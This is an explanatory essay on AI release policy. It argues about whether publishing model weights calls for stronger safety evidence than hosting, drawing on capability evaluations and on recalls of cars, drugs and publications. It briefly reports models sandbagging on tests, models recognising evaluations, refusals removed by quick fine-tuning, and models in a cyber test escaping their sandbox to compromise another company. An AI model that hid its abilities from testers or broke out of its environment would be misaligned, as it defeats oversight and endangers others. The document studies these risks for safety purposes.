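# Irreversible deployment and the cost of missing a dangerous capability in an AI model

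## Missed capabilities and the ways a model is released

Companies that build large AI models usually test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. These tests can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a finding that a model is dangerous when it is not. A missed capability is a dangerous ability that the tests did not find, whether the model already has it or someone can cheaply add it.

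The consequences of missing a dangerous capability may depend on how the developer released the model. Many models run only on servers that the developer controls, so it can change them or switch them off. Other developers publish the model as a file that anyone may download, and nobody can recall those copies. Some people conclude from this difference that a developer needs better evidence of safety before publishing a model than before hosting one. Their argument has five steps, and people dispute all of them.

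### What makes a capability dangerous

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as a task that a person or an AI system can perform under specific conditions, and how competently they can perform it. The conditions matter because a model that fails a task in a bare chat window may complete it once it can run code and try again.

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno calls a capability dangerous when it weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. Many impressive skills do not, and are harmless. Musheno compares the path to a ladder on which each actor already has some rungs, such as money or expertise, and AI may supply some of the missing ones. A model can explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply a centrifuge, so the same explanation is of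 little use to a hobbyist and perhaps quite useful to a state with a nuclear programme.

Testers can simulate cyber attacks fairly realistically because the whole operation happens on computers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, starts with "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden item. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks that no model could complete a year or so earlier. Each of those tasks tests one skill in isolation, so AISI also built a "cyber range", a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders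 and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI drew no conclusion about whether the model could attack a well-defended one.

That was in April, and by December two OpenAI models had solved a harder range in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). This range had stronger security than the earlier one and no deliberately planted way in.

Biology is harder to test because the last steps happen in a laboratory. One common method is the uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have, for example, only the internet. Musheno describes one in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. A laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing the multi-stage work. Whether a tester reported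 a worrying capability would therefore depend on which of the two exercises they ran. The lab result also does not rule out a modest effect, and it is limited evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Why a test can find nothing when something is there

Testers can confirm that a model is able to break into a test network by watching it do so, but if it fails, they learn only that it did not succeed with their set-up. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, states more generally that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

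Testers often miss a capability because they limit how much work the model can do. An agent, a model that works through a task on its own using tools, reads and writes text in small chunks called tokens. Testers cap the number of tokens to keep costs down and results comparable. AISI found that until recently the cap made little difference, because most models got stuck early and a larger budget raised costs without improving results. Newer models keep making progress as the budget grows. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the same models at a range of token budgets. Models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more, and no model completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million.

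A model's measured ability can depend heavily on how many tokens it is allowed to use. AISI estimates the longest cyber task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. For the leading models, that figure was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI argues that a score still rising when the budget runs out is a lower bound on what the model can do. On a healthcare benchmark, however, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. Extra computing seems to help most where an agent can check its own work, as it can with code.

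Effort also means skill in getting the best out of a model, which testers call elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites an observation by the testing organisation Apollo Research that models which fail without tools often succeed with a better set-up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to use careful prompting, extra training and tools to avoid underestimating its models. It gives the company half marks because the company never showed that its efforts would match those of a real attacker.

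A model may also perform below its ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The word need not imply a motive, since someone can train a model to do it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to underperform under certain conditions, and another team had to work out which ones. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, reports AISI's finding that models can sometimes sandbag when instructed to, with no evidence yet that they do so spontaneously.

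Models increasingly recognize that they are being tested. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for its Mythos 5.2 model, readings of the model's internal activity linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice. Those audits examined behaviour, not capability, and cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of how the awareness changed the model's choices. The figure is therefore a reason for caution about tests in general, but not evidence that Mythos 5.2 hid any skill.

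A model can become more capable after testing ends. Users can add better software, called scaffolding, that gives the model tools and organises its work. Computing also gets cheaper, so an amount that only a government could afford at release may later be within a criminal group's budget. Further training can change a test result quickly. In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned against reading much into this because the model had got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computers. A month later, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Strictly speaking, the testers had missed nothing, because Anthropic had changed the model, but outsiders who hold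 a model can change it too.

### Weights, safeguards and fine-tuning

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model. A model has open weights when its developer lets anyone download them.

A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from causing harm. Some safeguards are built into the weights, such as training a model to refuse certain requests. Others are applied outside the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers or a rule for closing abusive accounts. Any of them may leave the underlying capability in place. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards of the two OpenAI models before running them on its hardest range, so its results describe the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them.

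Testers can miss flaws in safeguards as well as dangerous capabilities. The Singapore Consensus mentions a system that gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw that people discovered only after the system's release. The developer of a hosted model can fix a flaw like that. It may also release a model that it suspects is dangerous and rely on the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies did so in 2025, adding protections because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices building biological weapons.

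Fine-tuning means training a finished model on additional data. Developers use it to teach refusals, and anyone with the weights can use it to remove them. According to AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, fine-tuning on a few dozen examples, which takes minutes, is enough to undo current methods of making a model resist such changes. Disabling a filter included in the download is even easier. Test results for a model with its safeguards on are therefore weak evidence of what it can do once the weights are public, so some developers also test a version with the refusals trained out.

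### From internal use to open weights

Access to a model can fall between open and closed. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. This section compares deployment modes, the ways of making a model available, by what the developer can still see and change.

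| Deployment mode | What the developer can still see | What the developer can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | All use, if it keeps logs | Everything |
| Hosted access for selected users | Who the users are and what they ask | The model, its safeguards and the list of users |
| General hosted access | Requests and answers, but often little about who sent them | The model and its safeguards, for everyone at once |
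| Hosted fine-tuning | The same, plus the data that customers train on | The same, plus which training data it accepts and which altered copies it keeps running |
| Gated download | Who obtained the weights from it, but not what they do with them | Who may download next, but not the copies already out |
| Open weights | Downloads, and whatever users choose to publish | What it offers from now on, but not the copies already out |

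A developer usually has the most control over a model when it is used only internally, but that control can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. CSIS gives an account of the incident.

The next step is to announce a model but hold it back from general release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Most people are familiar with general hosted access, through a chatbot app or a programming interface (API) that lets other software send requests to the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits Shevlane with the term "structured access" for the idea behind such arrangements, in which the developer keeps the power to enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access.

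Hosted fine-tuning slightly weakens the provider's control over a model. OpenAI began offering it for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, according to *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023). Customers submit their own training data and get access to an altered model, which may behave in ways that nobody tested. The weights stay on the provider's servers, so the provider can still delete the altered model.

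The larger loss of control comes when someone first downloads the weights. Under gated download, people must apply for the weights or accept terms before they get them. This gives the developer a list of names and perhaps a legal claim against anyone who breaks the terms, but no technical means of stopping them. With open weights, the developer doesn't even have the list. Open weights are not the same as open source. Meta, for example, published the weights of its Llama models under a restrictive licence and kept the training code private. The distinction makes little difference for a missed capability, since a licence is unlikely to deter someone planning an attack.

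A developer can use several of these modes at once. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion both as a hosted service and as a download, and fixing the hosted version of such a model does not fix the downloaded copies. In a staged release, a developer moves through the modes in order and decides at each step whether to continue. Someone who steals a model's weights could also release them without the developer's consent. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but doubted that current security would stop the most capable attackers.

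### The argument in five premises

1. Nobody can recall published weights.
2. The developer of a hosted model can correct it or withdraw it.
3. Some dangerous capabilities come to light only after release.
4. So the same missed capability does harm for longer under open weights. Its exposure window, the time from release until someone fixes it, withdraws it or makes it harmless by outside defences, is longer.
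5. So a developer needs stronger evidence of safety before publishing weights than before hosting the same model.

All five premises are contested. The last two are conclusions drawn from the earlier ones, but each adds a claim that a critic can reject. Websites can take down a published model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misusers, though not to determined ones. Correcting a hosted model requires the developer to notice the problem and have a fix that works. Hardly anyone denies that testers miss things, but it is unclear how often a miss is serious, or whether outside researchers would catch it sooner if they had the weights. A longer exposure window may also add little harm if another model offers the same capability, and early in 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones. Withholding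 weights also has drawbacks, so a person could accept the first four premises and still reject the fifth. Bengio and colleagues describe a policy debate over whether open-weight models should face more rigorous testing before release or be exempt from some of the rules.

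## Irreversible release and irreversible harm

The release of an AI model is irreversible if the developer cannot end other people's access to it. Harm that someone does with the model is irreversible if nobody can repair it. People often use "irreversible" for both at once, which makes the case for caution about open weights hard to assess.

Philosophers of technology have drawn a similar distinction for nuclear energy. Bergen (2015), in *Reversible Experiments*, calls a technology reversible only if people can stop developing and using it and can also undo its bad outcomes. Bergen concludes that deep burial of radioactive waste fails both tests, because countries are too committed to it to switch easily and because burial contains the waste without making it harmless. An AI model can easily pass one of these tests and fail the other.

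| | People can repair the harm | Nobody can repair the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer can end access** | A hosted model helps a fraudster trick a bank's customers. The provider closes the account and the bank refunds the money. | A hosted model helps someone, once, to make a lethal pathogen. The provider withdraws the model, but people have died. |
| **The developer cannot end access** | An open model writes spam. Nobody can recall the model, but filters catch most of the messages and recipients delete the rest. | An open model helps someone make a lethal pathogen. People die, and the next attacker can get the same help from another copy. |

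The first attack is equally deadly in both pathogen examples. Withdrawing the hosted model doesn't help the victims of that attack, but it stops a second attacker from using the model. Ending access limits how often a harm happens, but it doesn't reduce the severity of each instance as repair does.

Writing about AI discusses both irreversible harm and irreversible release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for the capabilities that the company tracks most closely. One is that the harm is "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or that no feasible remedy exists. This criterion applies equally to hosted and open models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) focuses on release, which it treats as irreversible once the weights become public. By this test, publishing the weights of a harmless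 model is also irreversible.

### Lost flexibility and unique losses

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein found a similar confusion in environmental law. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) writes that all losses are irreversible in a sense, because time is linear. If someone plays tennis instead of working, that afternoon is gone for good. If a government delays an oil project for five years, nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have. Likewise, if an AI developer holds back a model's weights for a year, researchers never get that year back. So anyone who calls a decision irreversible also has to say what it rules out and why that matters.

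Sunstein proposes two narrower meanings. One comes from economics and concerns lost flexibility. A person who takes a step they cannot undo gives up the chance to act on what they learn later. In one of Sunstein's examples, a couple might do far more to keep their options open before marrying if divorce is difficult than if it is easy. The idea of lost flexibility underlies Sunstein's precautionary principle for irreversible harm.

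The other meaning comes from environmental ethics and concerns the loss of things that nothing else can replace. If a species of tiger dies out, neither money nor a different species makes up for it. Sunstein claims only that such things differ in kind from what people get in exchange, not that they are infinitely valuable, and notes that people trade them off against other goods all the time. Sunstein thinks this meaning best fits extinction, while lost flexibility best fits climate change.

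The two meanings have different practical consequences. Lost flexibility is a reason to pay extra to avoid an irreversible step. The uniqueness of a loss should affect how people think about it, but Sunstein says this uniqueness does not imply any particular policy.

The argument about AI release relies on the idea of lost flexibility because it concerns what a developer can still do after learning of a missed capability. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw weights already released. Deaths make a miss worse, but a death caused with a hosted model is just as final as one caused with an open model. The uniqueness of human life is therefore a reason to demand strong evidence before any release, but by itself it gives no reason to treat the two kinds of release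 differently.

Lost flexibility alone does not justify special precautions either. Sunstein observes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but doesn't call for them. On this view, irreversibility makes an already serious harm worse. Publishing a small model for sorting recipes hardly matters, even though its developer gives up just as much control as one that publishes a leading model.

Either choice in a decision may also cause irreversible losses. Sunstein's example is that cutting fossil fuel use may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has permanent risks of its own. Withholding weights also causes permanent losses, including the lost year of research, although the developer can still publish the weights later.

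### How completely, how fast and at what cost

Sunstein suggests that reversibility may be a continuum, in which case the useful question is what it would cost to reverse an effect. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, also treats reversibility as a matter of degree, with absolute irreversibility at the far end. Verbruggen measures it by how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke the action, and whether anything can substitute for what was lost. For an AI model, it helps to ask how completely someone can undo the release or the harm, how fast, and at what cost.

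A model's release often cannot be fully undone. A provider can close a hosted model, but removing a model's public file from a website affects only people who have not yet downloaded it. Harm can also be only partly repairable. After a cyber attack on a hospital, an insurer may cover the money lost, but nobody can make leaked medical records private again. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable even when remedies exist, if they are inadequate.

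Speed matters because harm continues until the flaw is fixed. Tse and colleagues point out that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, while a fix for an open model works only if the people who build on it choose to install it. An attacker who wants to exploit the flaw will not install the fix.

A decision can become harder to undo over time. Bergen describes how this happens with buried nuclear waste. Operators can retrieve the first packages fairly easily, but retrieval gets harder as they seal packages in place and backfill the site, and it is no longer realistic after final closure. Hosted models can also become harder to withdraw as more businesses build products on them. With published weights, this happens much faster. A developer that uploads a file by mistake may be able to undo the release by deleting it within a minute, but probably not after a day.

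People can sometimes make a missed capability harmless without recalling the model. Suppose an open model turns out to be very good at exploiting one flaw in a widely used program. Once the program's maker has fixed the flaw and users have installed the update, that skill is of little use, even though the weights are still public. Tse and colleagues recommend this kind of response when a published model proves too dangerous, because the developer cannot reverse the release and the defences have to come from elsewhere. Such defences are much easier to provide for a single software flaw than for a new pathogen.

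### Theft, licences, devices and very large models

Several common situations fit the definition of an irreversible release only partly.

If someone steals the weights of a hosted model, the developer can still cut off every paying customer but not the thief. It makes sense to assess control separately for each copy, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* does when it describes the developer's means of control as lost "with respect to that copy" once someone has downloaded it. The damage depends on whether the thief keeps the weights private, sells them or publishes them. No standard of evidence applies directly to theft, because it is a risk of hosting and not a release decision. A developer with poor security should therefore regard a hosted release as only probably reversible.

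Sharing weights under a licence with vetted users is closer to an ordinary release, because a contract can require recipients to delete their copies on request. Most of them probably would, but a single dishonest or hacked recipient can make the weights public, and the risk of a leak rises with each added recipient. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers consider this kind of sharing as an alternative to full publication.

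A developer can keep more control by letting outsiders test a model before anyone receives the weights. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework jointly with the Chinese developer Z.AI, describe how the company released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then offered broader access and an API, and it published the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete, so it could have stopped the release at any point before then.

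A model that runs on customers' own devices is harder to classify. A phone maker might ship one to millions of people in its software, then later send out an update that deletes or replaces it. Most customers will lose the old version without noticing, but a phone that stays offline will keep it, and a skilled owner may be able to copy the weights before the update arrives. The maker can therefore end access for nearly everyone except the people determined to keep it. If the model has a dangerous capability, a serious attacker is likely to be one of those people.

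The last case is an open model so large that few people can run it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. On its launch page, Kimi (2026), the company recommends running the model on at least 64 accelerators, which are specialised AI chips. Hardly any individuals own that many. If 64 were a strict minimum, most potential misusers could not run the model.

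But 64 is a recommendation for running the model efficiently, and it can run on far fewer. The chip maker AMD ran it on a single system with 8 of its chips. The main obstacle is memory. According to the Kimi model card, the model uses only 104 billion of its weights at a time, but which ones it uses keeps changing, so in an ordinary set-up all of them have to be loaded. The file is about 1.56 terabytes. Runpod, which rents out computers, reports that a machine with 8 of Nvidia's B200 chips falls just short, with 1.536 terabytes, while one with 8 of the newer B300 chips has more than enough. Compressing the weights, a common way to fit a model onto less hardware, helps less than usual because Moonshot AI already published them in a compressed 4-bit form.

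A would-be user can rent such a machine, so the barrier is partly money. Tse and colleagues think the risk from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and retraining these models takes expertise as well as money. They add that one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered version for everyone else, who would still need the hardware but not the expertise.

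The size of Kimi K3 therefore limits who can use it now, but Moonshot AI has no way to end the access of those who can. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical model of release policies, Commey (2026) counts an actor as having access to Kimi K3 once the actor has both the weights and whatever is needed to run them. By that measure, people gain access at different times, and more will gain it as chips get cheaper. The release is as irreversible as that of a small model, but more of the exposure comes later, which gives defenders some time to prepare.

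### Which combinations call for extra caution

The mode of release matters most when a missed capability could cause serious, irreparable harm more than once. The clearest example is the open model that helps with a pathogen. Few people have both the wish and the skill to carry out a biological attack, so the provider of a hosted model has some chance of finding and fixing the problem before one of them tries to use the model. If the weights are public, they will still be available to that person even after the problem is found.

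The danger of irreversible release is easy to count twice, once as years of misuse and again as a penalty for being irreversible. Commey avoids this by adding up ordinary misuse over time and separately counting a one-time loss for harm that arises because nobody can recall the weights. The baseline sets that loss to zero for hosted access. Commey varies this assumption in other runs, because a hosted service can also cause a one-time loss, for instance if attackers compromise the provider.

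Releasing an open model requires much less caution if the only harm it can do is write spam. That harm is small and mostly repairable, although small repairs add up if they continue for years. A developer can reasonably accept weaker evidence for a hosted model whose worst likely effect is refundable fraud, if it watches for problems and corrects them.

A hosted model that could help with a pathogen attack is the hardest case for the argument. If the provider first learns of the capability from an outbreak, withdrawing the model comes too late for the people already infected. The provider therefore also needs strong evidence before release that the model lacks the capability or that its safeguards will hold. Publishing the weights would still be worse, because it would remove the external safeguards and leave the model available to the next attacker. But the ability to withdraw a model matters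 less as the share of the total harm that a single misuse could cause increases.

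## Recalling dangerous products and withdrawing published information

The first premise of the argument is that nobody can recall published weights. AI developers have tried to do so only a few times, so most of the evidence comes from other fields. Carmakers and drug companies routinely recall products, and governments have sometimes tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of print. These efforts often reduced or delayed the danger, but they rarely recovered every copy. The clearest success was possible because no copies had been distributed yet.

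### How a vehicle recall works

In the United States, a recall begins when a carmaker or the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), finds that a vehicle has a safety defect or does not meet a safety standard. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) describes the steps that follow. The carmaker files a report that identifies the affected vehicles, explains the fault and sets out a plan for a free repair. It must write to the owners within 60 days. If the parts are not ready by then, it sends a provisional letter and a second one later. It then reports the number of repairs to NHTSA every quarter for two years and once a year for three more.

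Carmakers know which vehicles contain the faulty part and can usually find the owners, who have good reason to want a free repair. Even so, by the fifth quarter of each recall, carmakers had dealt with only 61% of the vehicles in major manufacturers' recalls from 2010 to 2022. The rate ranged from 52% for recalls from 2015 to 69% for those from 2022. The calculation leaves out vehicles that carmakers report as exported, stolen or scrapped, although an exported car may still be on the road with its fault. NHTSA also cannot check the carmakers' counts. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, NHTSA's goal is a 100% repair rate for every recall.

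The share of recalled vehicles that get repaired depends heavily on the vehicle's age and on how soon a repair is available. Recalls of newer vehicles have generally reached about 87% completion, and the rate falls as vehicles get older. NHTSA suggests that this is because owners of new cars go back to the dealer for servicing and warranty work, whereas older cars change hands and the dealer loses touch with their owners. Carmakers eventually fix roughly 80% of the vehicles when they can offer a repair within 60 days of reporting a fault, but about half when the repair takes more than a year to arrive.

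Small recalls also leave some products unrepaired. In March 2025 Toyota began writing to the owners of 1,716 vehicles in which the driver's air bag might not inflate. By July 2026 it had repaired 1,389 of them, or 81%, up from 660 in its first quarterly count (NHTSA, 2026). Toyota could not reach the owners of 135 vehicles. Another 186 were neither repaired nor written off, and Toyota had made only 30 repairs in the latest quarter.

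### The Takata air bags

The largest vehicle recall in US history concerns air bags made by the Japanese company Takata. Their inflators can explode even in a minor crash and throw fragments at the people in the car. NHTSA's *Consumer Alert* of February 2026 about Fiat Chrysler vehicles reports more than 67 million recalled air bags, 28 confirmed deaths in the United States and at least 400 reported injuries.

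Few recalls have involved as much effort as the recall of Takata air bags. NHTSA says it ordered carmakers to repair the most dangerous vehicles first, appointed an independent monitor, and pressed carmakers to send mechanics to people's homes and to knock on doors. Twelve carmakers had a deadline at the end of 2017 for the highest-priority vehicles, and all twelve missed it. By January 2021, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021), the companies had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million of the 67 million inflators.

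Five years later, Fiat Chrysler had replaced more than 6.6 million Takata inflators but still had about 225,000 vehicles left to repair, and it told their owners to stop driving them. According to Digital Dealer's *CARFAX* (2026), the vehicle-history company CARFAX counted more than 5 million vehicles nationwide that still had defective Takata air bags.

The vehicles still unrepaired are also more dangerous than average. Takata inflators become more likely to explode with age, and the owners of old cars are the hardest to find. An earlier NHTSA *Consumer Alert* about Honda covered 8,200 vehicles, by then 20 to 22 years old, whose air bags had a 50% risk of rupture. The repair rate therefore overstates how much of the danger the recall removed.

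The recall was still well worth doing. Each new inflator protects the people in that car even if other cars go unrepaired, and one unrepaired air bag cannot turn into a thousand more. Deleting one copy of a computer file may protect no one if other copies remain, because a single remaining copy can be used to make thousands more.

### The withdrawal of Vioxx

Drug withdrawals can work much faster. At the end of September 2004, the drug company Merck withdrew its arthritis painkiller Vioxx worldwide. In a letter to pharmacists, Merck (2004) explained that in a trial with 2,600 patients, those taking Vioxx had a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes than those taking a placebo, beginning after 18 months of treatment. An earlier study, released in March 2000, had indicated a higher cardiovascular risk with Vioxx than with another painkiller, naproxen, but Merck's other trials had not found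 an increased risk.

The recall letter for Merck's arthritis drug Vioxx told pharmacists to stop dispensing it immediately. A contractor would contact them within five business days about returning their stock, and patients could mail their unused tablets to Indianapolis for a full refund. About two million people were taking Vioxx at the time, according to KFF Health News' *Recall of Merck Arthritis Drug Vioxx Recall Leads to New Questions*, and doctors had written more than 100 million prescriptions since 1999.

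Some patients must have kept leftover tablets. But anyone who ignored the warning would soon have run out, because only Merck could supply more and pharmacies had stopped selling it. Merck could therefore rely on cutting off the supply instead of having to find two million people. A hosted model can be withdrawn in a similar way, because it works only while the provider keeps running it. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using it without the provider.

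The withdrawal ended access to the product about as completely as possible, but it came after five years of sales and could not help people who had already had a heart attack.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Information is harder to take back, and governments have mostly tried to stop it before publication. In March 1979 the US government went to court to block an article in *The Progressive*, a political magazine, about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, said all the information came from unclassified sources.

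*United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979) weighs two mistakes, much as the argument about AI release does. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, while wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Warren called the difference a "disparity of risk" and added that people can repeal a bad law or correct a judge's error but cannot bring back the dead. The judge thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though it was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building such a bomb takes a large industry and many scientists. Warren accepted that other countries might get the bomb eventually but thought a delay could still matter a great deal, and the court blocked publication.

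The order held for about six months. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* describes how it failed. Physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator to point out that the information was already in published sources. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, described the secret in a letter to another senator, which a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published on Sunday 16 September.

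The government dropped its suit the next day. A spokesman told reporters the issue had become moot, according to UPI's *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979). Morland's article came out in November, eight months after the first court order. The magazine's editor put its legal costs so far at $150,000 and called the financial effect catastrophic, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*.

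The court order kept Morland's text out of print but did not keep the information secret, because other people could work out much the same thing. The court case may have encouraged them to try. An AI developer that withholds its weights could face a similar problem if another company trains an equally capable model. This problem is separate from copying, which can spread a file even if nobody else could have made it.

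The government had more success with an earlier attempt to suppress writing about the same weapon. On 20 March 1950, an agent of the Atomic Energy Commission seized and burned 3,000 copies of the April issue of Scientific American, which contained an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The agent also supervised the melting of four printing plates. He could seize every copy because none had yet gone out to readers. Still, it is unclear how much information the government protected. Physics Today's *H‐Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950) quotes the magazine's editor as saying that some of the deleted statements had appeared in print before. The original text eventually came out through a freedom-of-information request, according to MuckRock's *Read the Scientific American article the government deemed too dangerous to publish*.

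### The flu papers and the botulinum sequence

Biologists have also held back results, sometimes by agreement. In 2011, two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, submitted papers on versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, reviewed the papers before publication. According to NIH (2012), the agency that had funded the research, the board concluded that the details might let someone repeat the work to do harm and recommended against publishing the papers in full.

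The advice wasn't binding, but the journals *Science* and *Nature* followed it and held the papers. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind. It voted unanimously that the Wisconsin paper should appear in full, and 12 to 6 that the Dutch one should too, after further review and revision (NSABB, 2012). The government had just introduced a policy requiring its agencies to regularly review research on 15 dangerous pathogens, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. On 20 April the head of NIH announced that the government agreed to full publication, according to Akst's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov’t*.

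The board's first decision delayed the papers by about four months, which was possible only because they were still unpublished. It is hard to tell whether the delay made anyone safer, but it gave the scientists time to revise their papers and the government time to settle its policy.

Delaying publication had a clearer purpose in a 2013 case. Researchers at California's public health department had found what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, a very potent poison, and they left its gene sequence out of their papers because no treatment was known to work against it. Government scientists later found that an existing antitoxin worked, and the sequence has since become public. The researchers had a single, specific reason for withholding the sequence, and a laboratory test could show when that reason no longer applied. Few people had the sequence in the meantime, and they wanted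 to keep it secret.

### Three attempts to withdraw AI files

AI developers who withdrew files usually acted after strangers already had copies.

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights through BitTorrent. BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, which made copies somewhat harder to find, but the weights kept spreading. Meta's list of approved researchers did not help trace the new copies. In July, Meta made its next version, Llama 2, available for general download.

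WizardLM-2 is a closer test of withdrawal, because Microsoft researchers deleted the language model within hours of publishing it in April 2024. They apologised on 16 April in a post that Android Authority reproduces, saying they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxicity (offensive or harmful output). Microsoft's rules required an internal safety board to approve any model before release, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024).

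By then several people had downloaded the model. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that they put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face, the two sites from which Microsoft had removed it. OctoAI, which ran open models for customers, had added WizardLM-2 to its service at almost the same time as Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI kept the model available and published its own toxicity results. DeepInfra, a similar company, continued to offer the smaller version long afterwards: its page for *WizardLM-2-7B* (2024) has carried an advertisement for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a much newer model.

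Microsoft had missed a test of WizardLM-2 rather than failed one, and nobody seems to have found that the model was dangerous, so the people who reposted it had little reason to hesitate. If Microsoft had announced that the model could help with a biological attack, some of them might have behaved differently, and the hosting sites probably would have. But anyone seeking that kind of help would also have learned from the announcement which file to look for.

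The third case is LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to web images, with captions, which developers have used to train image generators. In December 2023 researchers at Stanford reported that some of the links led to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION, the German non-profit behind the list, took it offline and in August 2024 published a cleaned version with more than 2,000 links removed.

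LAION could not delete other people's copies of the old list or change the models that developers had already trained on it, but it had two advantages over Microsoft. First, the list contained links rather than images, so when a website removed an illegal image, the link stopped working in every copy of the list. Second, honest users had good reason to switch, because the old list put them at legal risk and the new one did the same job. The new list served a similar purpose to the free repair in a car recall.

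### Why some recalls worked better than others

| Case | Who had it when the withdrawal began | What the withdrawal achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Takata air bags | Owners of tens of millions of vehicles | Repair of most air bags, with millions of vehicles still unrepaired in 2026 |
| Vioxx | Pharmacies and about two million patients | Nearly full recall |
| *Scientific American*, 1950 | The publisher, before distribution | Full recall of the printed copies |
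| *The Progressive*, 1979 | The magazine, plus others who could work out the content | Eight months' delay |
| H5N1 papers | The authors, journals and reviewers | About four months' delay |
| Botulinum sequence | The discoverers and a few others | Delay, during which scientists tested a treatment |
| LLaMA | Approved researchers, then anyone | Somewhat less casual access |
| WizardLM-2 | Anyone who downloaded it in the first hours | Little, since copies were soon back on the same sites |
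| LAION-5B | An unknown number of developers | Less casual access, and a cleaned replacement |

Early action helped in nearly every case, but how early it has to be depends on the product. Merck withdrew Vioxx after five years and still stopped almost all use of it, while Microsoft acted after a few hours and was too late. The difference is mostly due to how easily each product can be copied. Making more Vioxx would have required a drug factory, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them perfectly for the price of the storage.

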